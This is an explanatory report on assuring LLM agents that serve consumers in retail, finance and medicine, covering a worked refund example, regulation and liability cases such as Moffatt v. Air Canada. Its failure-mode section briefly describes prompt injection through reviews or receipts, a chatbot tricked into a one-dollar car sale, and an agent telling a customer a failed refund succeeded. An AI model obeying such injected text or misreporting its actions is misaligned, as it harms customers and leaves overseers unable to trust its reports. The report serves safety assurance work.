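# Assuring the safety of LLM agents that serve consumers in medicine, finance and retail

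## What consumer-facing agents are and what it means to assure them

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. An LLM agent is a system in which such a model also chooses and carries out steps, including actions in other software, to complete a task. Consumer-facing agents do this for members of the public, for example by renewing a prescription, disputing a card payment or sending a shopper a refund. The deployer is the organisation that offers the agent to consumers, such as a clinic, bank or shop. The model provider is the company that supplies the underlying model. Assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

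Companies use the word "agent" loosely. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), observes that the label now covers older rule-based workflows with little autonomy. According to Mills, a genuine agent works out its own approach to a task, picks its own tools and judges when it needs to consult a person. SCL's *When AI Acts*, a legal commentary on British regulation, distinguishes systems that act from tools that only assist, such as one that drafts an email for someone to review. A system that reads the inbox and sends the replies is acting, and once it deals with third parties, consumer and data protection law apply in full.

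### One refund, from message to reply

A signed-in customer writes to an online shop that the kettle in her last order leaks and that she wants her money back. (The shop and all its figures are invented.)

The shop's software puts that sentence into a longer text for the model, along with the shop's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The next step, retrieval, searches the agent's knowledge sources and passes what it finds to the model. A knowledge source is any document, database or web page from which the agent takes what it tells the customer. In this example, the sources are the shop's help pages and returns policy. In a common design, software has already cut these documents into short passages, and it ranks the passages by how closely they match the customer's request. The best match here gives customers 60 days to return a faulty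 item for a full refund.

The model still lacks the order details, so it writes a tool call (a structured request to other software) to look up this customer's last purchase. The order system returns order 48213, which contained a $64 kettle and a $22 set of mugs and was delivered 33 days ago, within the 60 days. The model then writes a second tool call, "issue refund", with the order number and the amount, $64.

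At this point the model has only produced a line of text requesting the refund in a set format, and no money has moved. The shop's payment software then either carries out the request or refuses it. The shop can therefore build limits into that software, such as a $100 cap per refund, that apply regardless of what the model writes.

The payment software reports that the refund was accepted and the money is due in five working days. The model uses this result to write a reply telling the customer that $64 is on its way to her card. If the kettle had cost $140, the right step would have been escalation, which means handing the conversation or decision to a qualified person. Throughout, the shop should keep an audit trail, a protected record from which an outsider can reconstruct the information the agent received, what it said and what it did.

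### Where the request can go wrong

Even this small job has at least six weak points.

- A wrong or outdated source. Suppose the shop lengthened its return window from 30 days to 60 last month and left the old help page online. Retrieval picks the old page and the agent turns down a valid claim, with every later step working as designed. The problem is a general one: Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, list conflicting and outdated sources among the known hazards of retrieval in medicine, for instance during pandemics.
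- An invented statement. The model may promise a free replacement lid that no policy mentions. The usual name is hallucination, and good retrieval does not cure it: Ye and colleagues cite audits in which medical models often referred to papers that did not fully support the claims attached to them.
- A wrong or unauthorised action. The agent refunds $86, the whole order, or refunds somebody else's order, or gets round the $100 ceiling because the shop wrote the limit only into the instructions and not into the payment software. How much this matters depends largely on whether anyone can undo it.
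- A missed escalation. The customer mentions that the kettle scalded her son, and the agent processes the refund and wishes her a nice day. Or she asks for a person and gets another offer of automated help. California has legislated on that second case: from 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), businesses must try to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or call back.
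- A reply that misreports what the agent did. The payment software times out, and the model tells the customer that her money is on its way. She has no reason to doubt it for five working days.
- Prompt injection, meaning text placed where the agent will read it in order to make the agent follow the writer's instructions. A customer can type it into the chat. A stranger can also hide it in a product review, a forwarded receipt or a web page that retrieval later picks up, and then the customer may be the victim. The attack works because the shop's instructions, the policy paragraph and the stranger's text all reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which parts carry authority.

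A reviewer who read only the conversation would miss many of these. The refusal under the old policy and the false confirmation both produce polite, fluent transcripts. To catch them, the reviewer must compare the transcript with the current policy and the payment system's record.

### What such agents do in late 2026

Retail and travel companies publish the firmest numbers. Airbnb's AI customer service resolved about 40% of support issues without human intervention in the third quarter of 2026, up from 33% the quarter before, according to analysts quoted in Dow Jones' *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026). A Chinese report on the company's results, 凤凰网's *Airbnb三季度营收49亿美元同比增19%，新增120亿美元回购授权* (2026), attributes the 40% to Airbnb itself and adds that the assistant works in more than 50 languages. Support cost per booking fell by about 17% over the year. These effects are large,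 but a resolution rate counts cases that closed without a member of staff, whether or not they closed correctly. Depending on the company's definition, it could also count a customer who gave up as a success.

An agent that can handle the refund in the example is now close to an off-the-shelf product. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services has added both functions to the agents it sells to customer service departments. *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), a press release from the payments company Klarna, describes a broader assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that finds a product, buys it and handles the return. Klarna opened only a waiting list in November, so the release suggests where these products are heading but doesn't yet show wide use.

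In finance, there is better evidence about firms in general than about named banks. Mills cites a 2026 global survey in which AI-powered customer support was the leading front-office use, at 74%. More than half of industry respondents were piloting or deploying agents, though mostly for narrow jobs under human oversight. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that by November the FCA described firms as moving from experiments to deployment. The tools that bank customers use can be more modest. *Fifth Third injects AI into its mobile app* (Crosman, 2026) describes an American bank's new "navigational aid", which gets customers to what they need in fewer steps, a much more limited task than moving their money. Mills expects firms to automate routine, reversible work from end to end and to keep human approval, review or escalation for cases such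 as disputed transactions.

Medicine is more cautious still, at least in the research literature. Ye and colleagues sort medical systems into four levels. Systems at the first level explain things in plain words, such as what an MRI is or what a lab report means, and give no personal advice. Systems at the second level extract and combine information from records. Those at the third make recommendations for a particular patient but take no action. Agents at the fourth plan and prepare actions, such as drafting an order and queuing it for a clinician's signature. No level covers agents that act first and have their work reviewed later. Practice has started to move beyond this scale, with pilots in Utah that let AI systems renew some prescriptions and, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026, issue new ones for acne.

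British regulators expect agents to take on a wider range of tasks. The DRCF, a forum of four regulators, says agents could take over "life admin" such as booking holidays and renewing policies.

### What assurance consists of

Assurance starts from a claim that names a use, because a critic cannot test a claim as vague as "our agent is safe". An intended use is a written statement of what the agent is for, whom it serves, and what it must not do. The invented shop might write that its agent answers questions about orders, refunds domestic purchases up to $100 for signed-in customers, gives no advice on injuries, and pays the wrong amount in fewer than one refund in 1,000.

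That last figure determines how much evidence the shop needs. A hundred test refunds without a mistake would not be enough, because an agent that errs once in every 100 cases, ten times the rate the claim allows, still has a 37% chance of passing a hundred independent tests (0.99 to the power of 100). Other parts of the claim need different kinds of evidence. To check the ceiling, for example, the shop can send the payment software requests for $101 and see whether it refuses them.

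Someone must also be able to challenge the evidence. This could be the deployer's own risk committee, an outside auditor, a regulator or a court. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) ties accountability to identifiable people, a mechanism for questioning them, the possibility of consequences, and records that make actions traceable. On this view, a committee could not meaningfully challenge the evidence if it received only a summary it could not check, or if its objections had no effect.

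Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which assurance fails after a seemingly careful launch. A bank's risk committee approves a model, the bank adapts it to answer mortgage questions, and engineers release it to some customers. Months later, a loan officer passes on a complaint that a customer followed the assistant's guidance and the bank's underwriters then found the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. To investigate, the bank must know which model version was live that day, which instructions and settings it ran with, and who approved them. In many organisations those facts are scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads, so the bank may well have done the assurance work and still be unable to prove it.

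### Testing a model and assuring a system

Model providers and researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Medical models now do very well on questions in the style of licensing exams. Ye and colleagues argue that such scores are only part of an assessment, because most benchmarks mark answers to questions and so rarely test consistency, fairness, auditability or how well a system expresses uncertainty. They want evaluators to ask whether a system is sufficient for a defined purpose and level of autonomy.

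The refund shows why the distinction matters. The stale help page, the missing ceiling in the payment software and the lack of a route to a human are all faults in what the shop built around the model. The shop could switch to a better model and still have all three. It could also change one paragraph of policy and alter what the agent tells thousands of customers, without changing any benchmark score. Mills similarly concludes that assurance in finance has to cover the model, its data, the surrounding workflow and the people accountable for the outcome. Because products, fraud patterns and customers also change, Mills rules out one-off assurance for riskier uses.

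### Who answers for what

More than two companies are often involved in producing a single reply. OpenAI's *Richpanel helps companies automate 50% of support in 30 days*, a marketing page from November 2026, describes one example. OpenAI supplies three models to Richpanel, a startup. Richpanel uses two of them to equip support agents with tools and procedures and the third to hold the conversations. Its client companies then use these agents to serve their customers.

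The model provider is the party that can test the model's general behaviour, document its limits and conditions of use, and identify each version. It cannot know that a particular shop left an old returns page online. The deployer is responsible for catching such problems, and for the intended use, the agent's permissions, the escalation route, testing the whole system and putting things right for customers. Ojewale and colleagues also recommend that the deployer record which model and version it chose, what restrictions applied, and which provider documents it relied on.

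Regulators mostly hold the deployer responsible first. Albu reports that the FCA holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible whether the firm built the system or bought it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority applies the same consumer law to human and AI agents, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reads its guidance as also barring businesses from overstating what their systems can do. A Canadian tribunal had already made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot misinformed. Deployers therefore answer for a component they usually cannot inspect, and Ojewale and colleagues point out that failures tend to emerge at the boundaries between organisations. A deployer can reduce this problem with a contract that requires notice of model changes and access to test results, but it probably cannot eliminate it.

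### Why consumers are different from professional users

Both advisers and shoppers use AI at L'Oréal. An adviser who once clicked through about 15 screens to issue a discount code now types a prompt, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), and shoppers at two of its brands use AI to track orders and get answers. The adviser has issued such codes before and has a fair chance of noticing a wrong one. The shopper is less likely to notice a wrong answer because she asked about something she didn't know. In the mortgage case, too, the customer learned of the mistake only when a professional underwriter reviewed the full file.

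Professional oversight can also fail. Mills warns that human reviewers do poorly when they are overloaded or trust the output too readily. In a second hypothetical case from Ojewale and colleagues, clinicians use an AI note-drafting tool while follow-up of abnormal test results declines. Still, professionals have training, access to records and a duty to check. Most customers have none of these, so a deployer has less reason to rely on them to catch errors.

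Consumers also bear the harm directly, as lost money, an unsuitable loan or the wrong medicine, and may not know what recourse they have. About 26% of the UK consumers in Mills's research trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, with limited awareness that formal routes to recourse will not apply. One in five UK adults is open to letting AI make financial decisions, and demand is strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments. These figures don't measure whether consumers can spot a bad answer, but bad answers on these subjects are hard to spot and can take years to show. A warning to check the answer is of little use to consumers who have no means of checking it. The FCA wants AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of the financial information their models generate and, Albu reports, to back them with operational safeguards.

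## Rules that bind every consumer-facing agent, and retail customer service

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and that a passenger who had already travelled could claim one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to another page on the site, where the airline ruled out claims made after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduction within a week, but did not receive it. The following February, an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that its reply had linked to the page with the airline's policy.

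In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that a chatbot is just a part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for everything on that site. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline also relied on the terms of its tariff, but that defence failed because the airline never produced those terms.

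Moffatt had to show negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts: the airline owed a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. Rivers found all five. The damages of C$650.88 were the difference between what Moffatt paid for the flights and the bereavement fare. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

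### How far the ruling reaches

The decision is better known than its legal weight warrants. The tribunal hears only claims up to C$5,000, the Canadian law firm Lerners notes, and its decisions do not bind courts. In a message to a mailing list of legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats the decision as an incremental step from older cases about pre-programmed tools.

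Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and in November 2022 it may well have been a scripted system without a language model. The principle therefore covers false statements on a company's website, whatever software produced them, but it does not address wrong actions, such as a refund to the wrong card.

Two of the airline's failures were due to a lack of evidence, and a better-prepared company might do better on both. It could produce its terms, though it would then have to show that they were fair. It could also produce records of testing and correction to show that it took reasonable care, but it is hard to say how much those records would help if the answer was plainly wrong.

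It also matters whether the customer reasonably relied on what the agent said. In December 2023, a visitor to a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website tricked its chatbot into agreeing to sell him an SUV for one dollar. Someone who does that can hardly claim to have relied on the chatbot's answer. Customers of Cursor, a coding tool, were in a much stronger position in April 2025, when its support agent told them about a device limit that the company had never adopted.

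A later German ruling is consistent with *Moffatt*, though it does not concern customer service. Moody (2026), in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, reports that the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google over AI-written search summaries that falsely tied two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content because the software rewrites what it finds and makes connections that do not appear in the linked pages. Moody adds that there are still few rulings on AI-based services.

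### General law in place of a licence

Unlike a bank or a doctor, a shop that sells kettles usually doesn't need a licence, so no regulator checks its agent before launch, and the shop's duties come from law that applies to every trader.

Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, a business is responsible for an agent's conduct as it would be for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance says the business should test the agent before deployment, check regularly that it gives the right results, and act quickly when it doesn't, especially where the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable ones. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the statutes behind it are. Breaching them can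 cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, plus compensation.

The CMA can now impose such fines without going to court, and HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) confirms that this power covers conduct by agents. Cochrane's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) counts 20 investigations since the regime began, with over £11.8 million in fines and £2.3 million in redress in the six months to October.

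The duty not to mislead consumers covers omissions as well as errors. In one of the CMA's examples, an agent that compares deals should disclose how much of the market it has looked at and any links with suppliers. A business should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions.

Refunds are hard to handle correctly because several time limits apply at once. Suppose the invented kettle shop sold to British customers. Under regulations from 2013, an online shopper can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery for any reason. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, she can return faulty goods for a full refund within 30 days, and after that her first remedy is normally a repair or replacement. The shop's own policy allows a refund for faulty goods up to day 60. If her kettle is faulty, she can get her money back on day 33 only because of the shop's policy.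 On day 70, an agent given only the policy will tell her she is too late. That answer matches the help page but is wrong in law, because the Act still entitles her to a repair or replacement.

The CMA wants someone with appropriate experience to review refund conversations regularly for this kind of mistake, and to check that the decision fits the reason for the request, the time limits and the amount due. It also asks for "a human in the loop", which could mean that a person must approve every decision. But its worked examples describe regular review of conversations, so reviewing a well-designed sample is probably enough for routine refunds. The CMA sets no sampling rate, so the shop has to justify its own.

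In Britain, a term saying that customers rely on the assistant at their own risk probably wouldn't protect the shop. An unfair term does not bind a consumer under the 2015 Act, and a company that invites customers to ask its agent about their rights can't easily deny responsibility for the answers.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The ban's wording covers false statements by software as well as those by clerks. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against DoNotPay over claims about what its advertised "robot lawyer" could do. Because the case concerned advertising, it is more relevant to overstated abilities than to a support agent's mistakes. State law can be more specific, as in California's 15-minute rule for reaching a person.

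### Personal data and decisions made by software alone

An agent handling a refund reads the customer's name, address, purchase history and whatever else they type. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) draws practical advice from a March paper by the DRCF, the forum of Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. Businesses should give an agent only the data it needs, keep auditable records, and set clear thresholds for when it must defer to a person. Where a decision has legal or other significant consequences, human involvement must be more than a formality.

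The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts software from making decisions of that kind alone. Where it allows them, for instance because a contract requires them, the customer can generally still give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to step in. Britain loosened the restriction in 2025 but kept similar safeguards. Refusing a $64 refund probably falls below the threshold, but closing an account for suspected fraud or refusing credit at the checkout may well cross it. A shop should therefore sort its agent's decisions by how serious their consequences are before launch, and give the people who review the serious ones enough time, information and authority to change the result.

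More detailed rules are on the way. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in October that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). It also opened a call for evidence to shape guidance and a statutory code. The questions cover tamper-evident logs, identifiers for agents, and session isolation, which means keeping one customer's conversation and data out of another's (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). None of these is a specific duty yet, but a company designing an agent now would be unwise to ignore them, since logs and isolation are expensive to add later.

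### The EU AI Act after the July 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act applies to shops, banks and clinics alike, with duties that depend on what a system does and how risky its use is. Summaries written before July 2026 are likely to give the wrong dates, because the Act has since been amended. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The regulation says that late technical standards and late national arrangements made the burden heavier than lawmakers had expected.

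The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, in Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment did not postpone it, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* summarises the European Commission's guidelines on the duty, which cover AI agents and require a clear, accessible notice by the first interaction at the latest. The Act lets a company omit the notice where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person, but a deployer gains little by relying on this exception. According to AKOS, the duty applies only to systems that interact directly with people, so it does not cover an agent that only sorts refund claims behind the scenes.

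Article 50(1) binds the "provider" of the whole AI system, which need not be the company that supplied the language model. A shop that builds an agent on a bought model and puts it into service under its own name is probably the provider. If the shop buys a finished agent, the vendor is usually the provider, but the shop should check that the notice still appears after it redesigns the chat window. RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act* warns that makers of healthcare products with AI components may also be subject to the rule.

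Article 50(2) separately requires providers to mark AI-generated text, sound and images so that software can detect them. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Logging works differently. The Act's requirement that a system record events automatically applies only to high-risk systems, along with duties on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. Deployers of those systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. There are two routes into the high-risk class, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for each:

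- Listed uses, such as access to essential services: 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, so it could catch a bank's agent that decides who gets a loan. An agent that only reports a balance is unlikely to qualify.
- AI in products that EU safety law already regulates: 2 August 2028. A medical agent that legally counts as a device may fall here.

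An ordinary refund agent is in neither group, so the AI Act requires disclosure but not logging. The shop still needs records to answer a customer's claim or to show the CMA that it did any monitoring. The amendment also softened the duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy, whereas the old text required them to ensure it.

### When the customer sends an agent

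Shoppers are starting to use what regulators call personal AI agents, each of which deals with many businesses on one person's behalf. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by its four member regulators on 30 October, describes the work under way on these agents, how the regulators will collaborate, and how existing legal frameworks apply. On 16 November the same regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

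Eight days later Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain, and the CMA (2026) published its view of what suppliers of such products owe their users. When users choose how much access and autonomy to give the agent, they need to understand what the different levels imply. They must also be able to change those settings easily. The terms should match the marketing and should not surprise users about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Meta had already changed its terms after talks with the CMA, which has said it will keep reviewing how Muse works in practice.

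These rules bind the agent's supplier, but the shop on the other side has a more immediate problem: it often can't tell who is asking. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites figures from Arkose Labs, a security company. Arkose classed 77.4% of all agent sessions as legitimate, against 7.9% for known bots. In 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions, the agent had not verifiably identified itself or the person behind it. Arkose sells protection against bots and classified the sessions itself, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. Still, they suggest that a shop that blocked every agent would turn away many real customers.

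*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) proposes that a shop make three checks before any consequential action. The shop first verifies the digital signature of the agent's operator. It then checks whether the customer's permission covers this exact action and is still valid. Finally, it applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a requirement that the customer confirm again. The shop also sends the customer a receipt so that she can challenge what happened.

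In an invented example, a customer's agent has permission to spend up to $100 until Friday. It asks a shop to refund a leaking kettle to her original card and order a $140 replacement. The signature is valid and the permission covers the refund, so the shop pays it. The replacement exceeds the limit, so the shop asks the customer herself whether to order it.

The first two checks work only if the agent declares itself. Loosemore points out that some agents act through the customer's ordinary browser session, where the shop may see only a signed-in shopper. In that case the shop can rely only on the third check, which works the same whether a person or an agent is clicking. It is also the check that limits the damage when an attacker has hijacked a properly signed agent.

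A customer who lets an agent shop for them has not agreed to everything else the agent might do, either. An agent with permission to return a kettle has no obvious need for five years of order history, and the shop remains responsible for the personal data it gives the agent.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so the people and companies behind it have to honour the deals it makes. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. A customer who lets her agent buy a kettle is therefore probably bound by the purchase, as is a shop whose agent accepts the order.

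An agent that exceeds its permission is a harder case. If the shop could see the $100 limit and took $140 anyway, it has a weak claim to the money. If the agent clicked through her signed-in browser, the shop could not have known about the limit, and the loss more likely falls on her or on the agent's supplier. Courts could divide liability differently. In Britain, payments that agents instruct also concern the FCA. The 14-day right to cancel makes fault matter less, since a British customer can return an ordinary online purchase without proving whose mistake it was, but it doesn't cover a hotel room booked for a fixed date.

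Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that developers can steer consumers' agents towards the developers' own interests, and that no rules currently require them to disclose such conflicts. It recommends a duty of loyalty, especially in health and finance. A draft American bill, the AI AGENT Act, would take a similar approach. In a summary of the bill, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) argues that an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", roughly as a trustee would.

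### Duties and the evidence for them

The table is for a shop that serves customers in Britain and the EU. The evidence column contains practical suggestions, since the law rarely requires a particular document.

| Duty | Main basis | Evidence that would show it is met |
|---|---|---|
| Give accurate answers on prices, products and rights, without misleading omissions | UK consumer law; Civil Resolution Tribunal on reasonable care | Test questions with answers checked against current policy and law; dated reviews of real conversations and complaints |
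| Honour refund and cancellation rights | Consumer Rights Act 2015; 2013 regulations; the shop's own terms | Test cases on both sides of each time limit, for faulty goods and changed minds; agent decisions matched to payment records |
| Use fair terms | Consumer Rights Act 2015 | Dated copies of the terms, with a legal review that compares them with the marketing and the agent's replies |
| Tell customers they are dealing with AI | AI Act, Article 50(1); CMA guidance | Dated recordings of the first message in every channel, including voice and mobile |
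| Limit the agent to the personal data it needs | UK and EU data protection law | A list of the data each tool call can read, with reasons; failed attempts to open another customer's order |
| Provide real human involvement in significant decisions | UK and EU data protection law | A list of decision types sorted by consequence; records of how often reviewers changed the result and how long they took |
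| Find and correct faults quickly | CMA guidance | An incident list with the dates of discovery and repair, the customers affected and the money repaid |
| Establish whether the agent is high-risk, and keep logs if it is | AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A signed classification tied to the intended use, reviewed whenever that use changes; a sample case reconstructed from the logs |
| Act for a customer's agent only within her permission | Contract and data protection law; Loosemore's checks as a method | The permission as the shop received it, the customer's confirmation of unusual actions, and the receipt sent to her |

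## What medical regulators expect

Some of the things an agent does for patients make it a medical device, and devices have to meet legal requirements before they reach the market. A clinic therefore often can't put an agent online without asking a regulator first, as a shop usually can with a refund agent.

Suppose an American clinic wants an agent to book appointments, suggest ways to sleep better, draft treatment suggestions for the clinic's doctors, tell patients with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department, and renew blood pressure prescriptions. American law assesses each of these functions separately, so some functions in a single chat window could be medical devices and others not.

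### When an agent becomes a device in the United States

Under federal law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate a technology as a device merely because it includes AI, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out. The FDA judges intent from a product's advertising and design as well as its disclaimers, so a "not medical advice" disclaimer does little to help a company that promotes its agent as a symptom checker.

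In 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of the definition. Three of these exclusions matter to the clinic:

- Administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and claims. The booking function is outside device law.
- General wellness, meaning software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no link to diagnosing or treating disease. The sleep tips are outside too, unless the clinic claims that they treat insomnia. The FDA updated its guidance on low-risk wellness products in January 2026.
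- Some clinical decision support. The software must work from medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines, and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must advise a health professional, who must be able to review the basis of each recommendation without relying mainly on the software. The draft suggestions for doctors could qualify if the doctors can see the reasons behind them.

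The exclusion for decision support covers only advice to professionals, so it does not apply to an agent that advises patients directly. The FDA also updated its guidance on that exclusion in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it. The update gave makers more freedom to offer a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but only in tools for professionals.

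The chest pain and prescription functions are therefore probably devices. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules against some simple patient software. One example in its 2022 policy on software functions is a checklist that turns common symptoms into a list of possible conditions and advice on when to see a doctor. An agent that questions one patient at length and then tells her to stay at home does much more than such a checklist, but the FDA has not published a clear line between the two. A clinic or vendor in doubt can ask the agency for written feedback before filing anything.

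Once a function is a device and the FDA enforces the rules, its maker must register, run a quality system, and report deaths and serious injuries. Most moderate-risk devices also need a 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. New types of device and high-risk devices take more demanding routes. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a narrow LLM function from UpDoc for use under clinician supervision.

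### The discussion paper of August 2026

None of these rules specifies how a maker can prove that a conversational agent is safe. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026, is the agency's first broad attempt to address this. The 30-page paper has 26 questions for the public.

The FDA's discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and companies are not required to follow it. The FDA says the paper changes no policy, sets no expectations for future applications, and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) compares it with the agency's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, which led to an action plan in 2021 and to key guidance years after that. Formal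 policy on generative AI could likewise be months or years away. Until then, individual clearances may show more about what the FDA will accept than any document does, as happened after the 2019 paper.

#### The two-axis grid

The FDA would judge each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence has four levels: providing information that points to no particular action, providing information that directs the user to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. Potential harm ranges from limited to severe. The FDA would want more evidence as independence and potential harm increase.

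Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, reproduces the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising on whether chest pain needs emergency care or on how to adjust insulin ranks high, even though the software only gives information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting a set of orders for clot-dissolving drugs to treat a stroke.

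The FDA might rate functions that patients use as more dangerous, because patients are less able to check the output. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. The FDA would judge whole conversations, since a chat that starts with general information can end up telling the patient what to do. It would count both unnecessary and missed escalation as harms, so an agent could not pass by sending everyone to hospital.

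On this grid, the clinic's chest pain function directs action and has severe consequences. For renewals, the agent acts under supervision if a doctor approves each one and is fully autonomous if nobody does. The consequences of a renewal depend on the drug and the patient, and wrongly refusing one can also cause harm.

Covington notes that the grid doesn't settle whether a function is a device, how much evidence each position requires, or how the positions relate to the three existing legal classes of device. The clinic could therefore place its chest pain function on the grid with some confidence and still not know how many test conversations to run.

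#### Ten elements to benchmark

Before launch, the FDA would assess a device somewhat as medicine assesses a doctor, first testing its competence and then observing its performance in practice. The tests would cover the finished product as patients will use it, including the language model, instructions and safeguards. The table lists the ten elements as Innolitics reports them, with invented failures in the last column. A maker would use the elements that fit its device.

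| Element | What testers would look for | A failure by the clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: recognising danger and escalating | Time to escalation as symptoms develop; false reassurance; too much or too little escalation | The patient mentions chest tightness and the agent carries on with the renewal |
| Safety: staying within scope | Resistance to prompt injection, emotional pressure and gradual drift; needless refusals | A patient talks the agent into renewing an opioid |
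| Safety: expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | False confidence about contested or outdated information | It presents an old blood pressure target as settled |
| Clinical proficiency: knowledge and accuracy on the task | Current guidelines, interactions, contraindications, special groups of patients | It renews an ACE inhibitor for a pregnant patient |
| Clinical proficiency: gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions; conclusions reached too early | It never asks about dizziness or new medicines |
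| Clinical proficiency: numbers and measurements | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values | It accepts a typed reading of 1300/80 |
| Clinical proficiency: communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording, users' tendency to trust the machine too much | The patient can't tell whether to take one tablet or two |
| Generalisability: robustness | The same result across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations | It approves or escalates depending on the order in which she lists her medicines |
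| Generalisability: performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy | It misses more warning signs in messages from less fluent writers |
| Agentic competence | Planning within safety limits, noticing tool errors, human checkpoints before irreversible actions | The pharmacy system times out, and the agent sends the prescription twice |

The agentic element matters most for agents that act, since an agent could do well on every other row and still send the duplicate prescription. The FDA asks whether autonomous steps, outside tools and fewer chances for human review call for extra checks, but it does not propose separate rules for agents. It also accepts that some agents in health care are not devices.

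The FDA would want test methods and pass marks set in advance, and graders independent of both the device maker and the model developer. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's conversations against written criteria, would need the same independence. The agency is also wary of public benchmarks because their questions may have been in a model's training data and may not reflect real patients.

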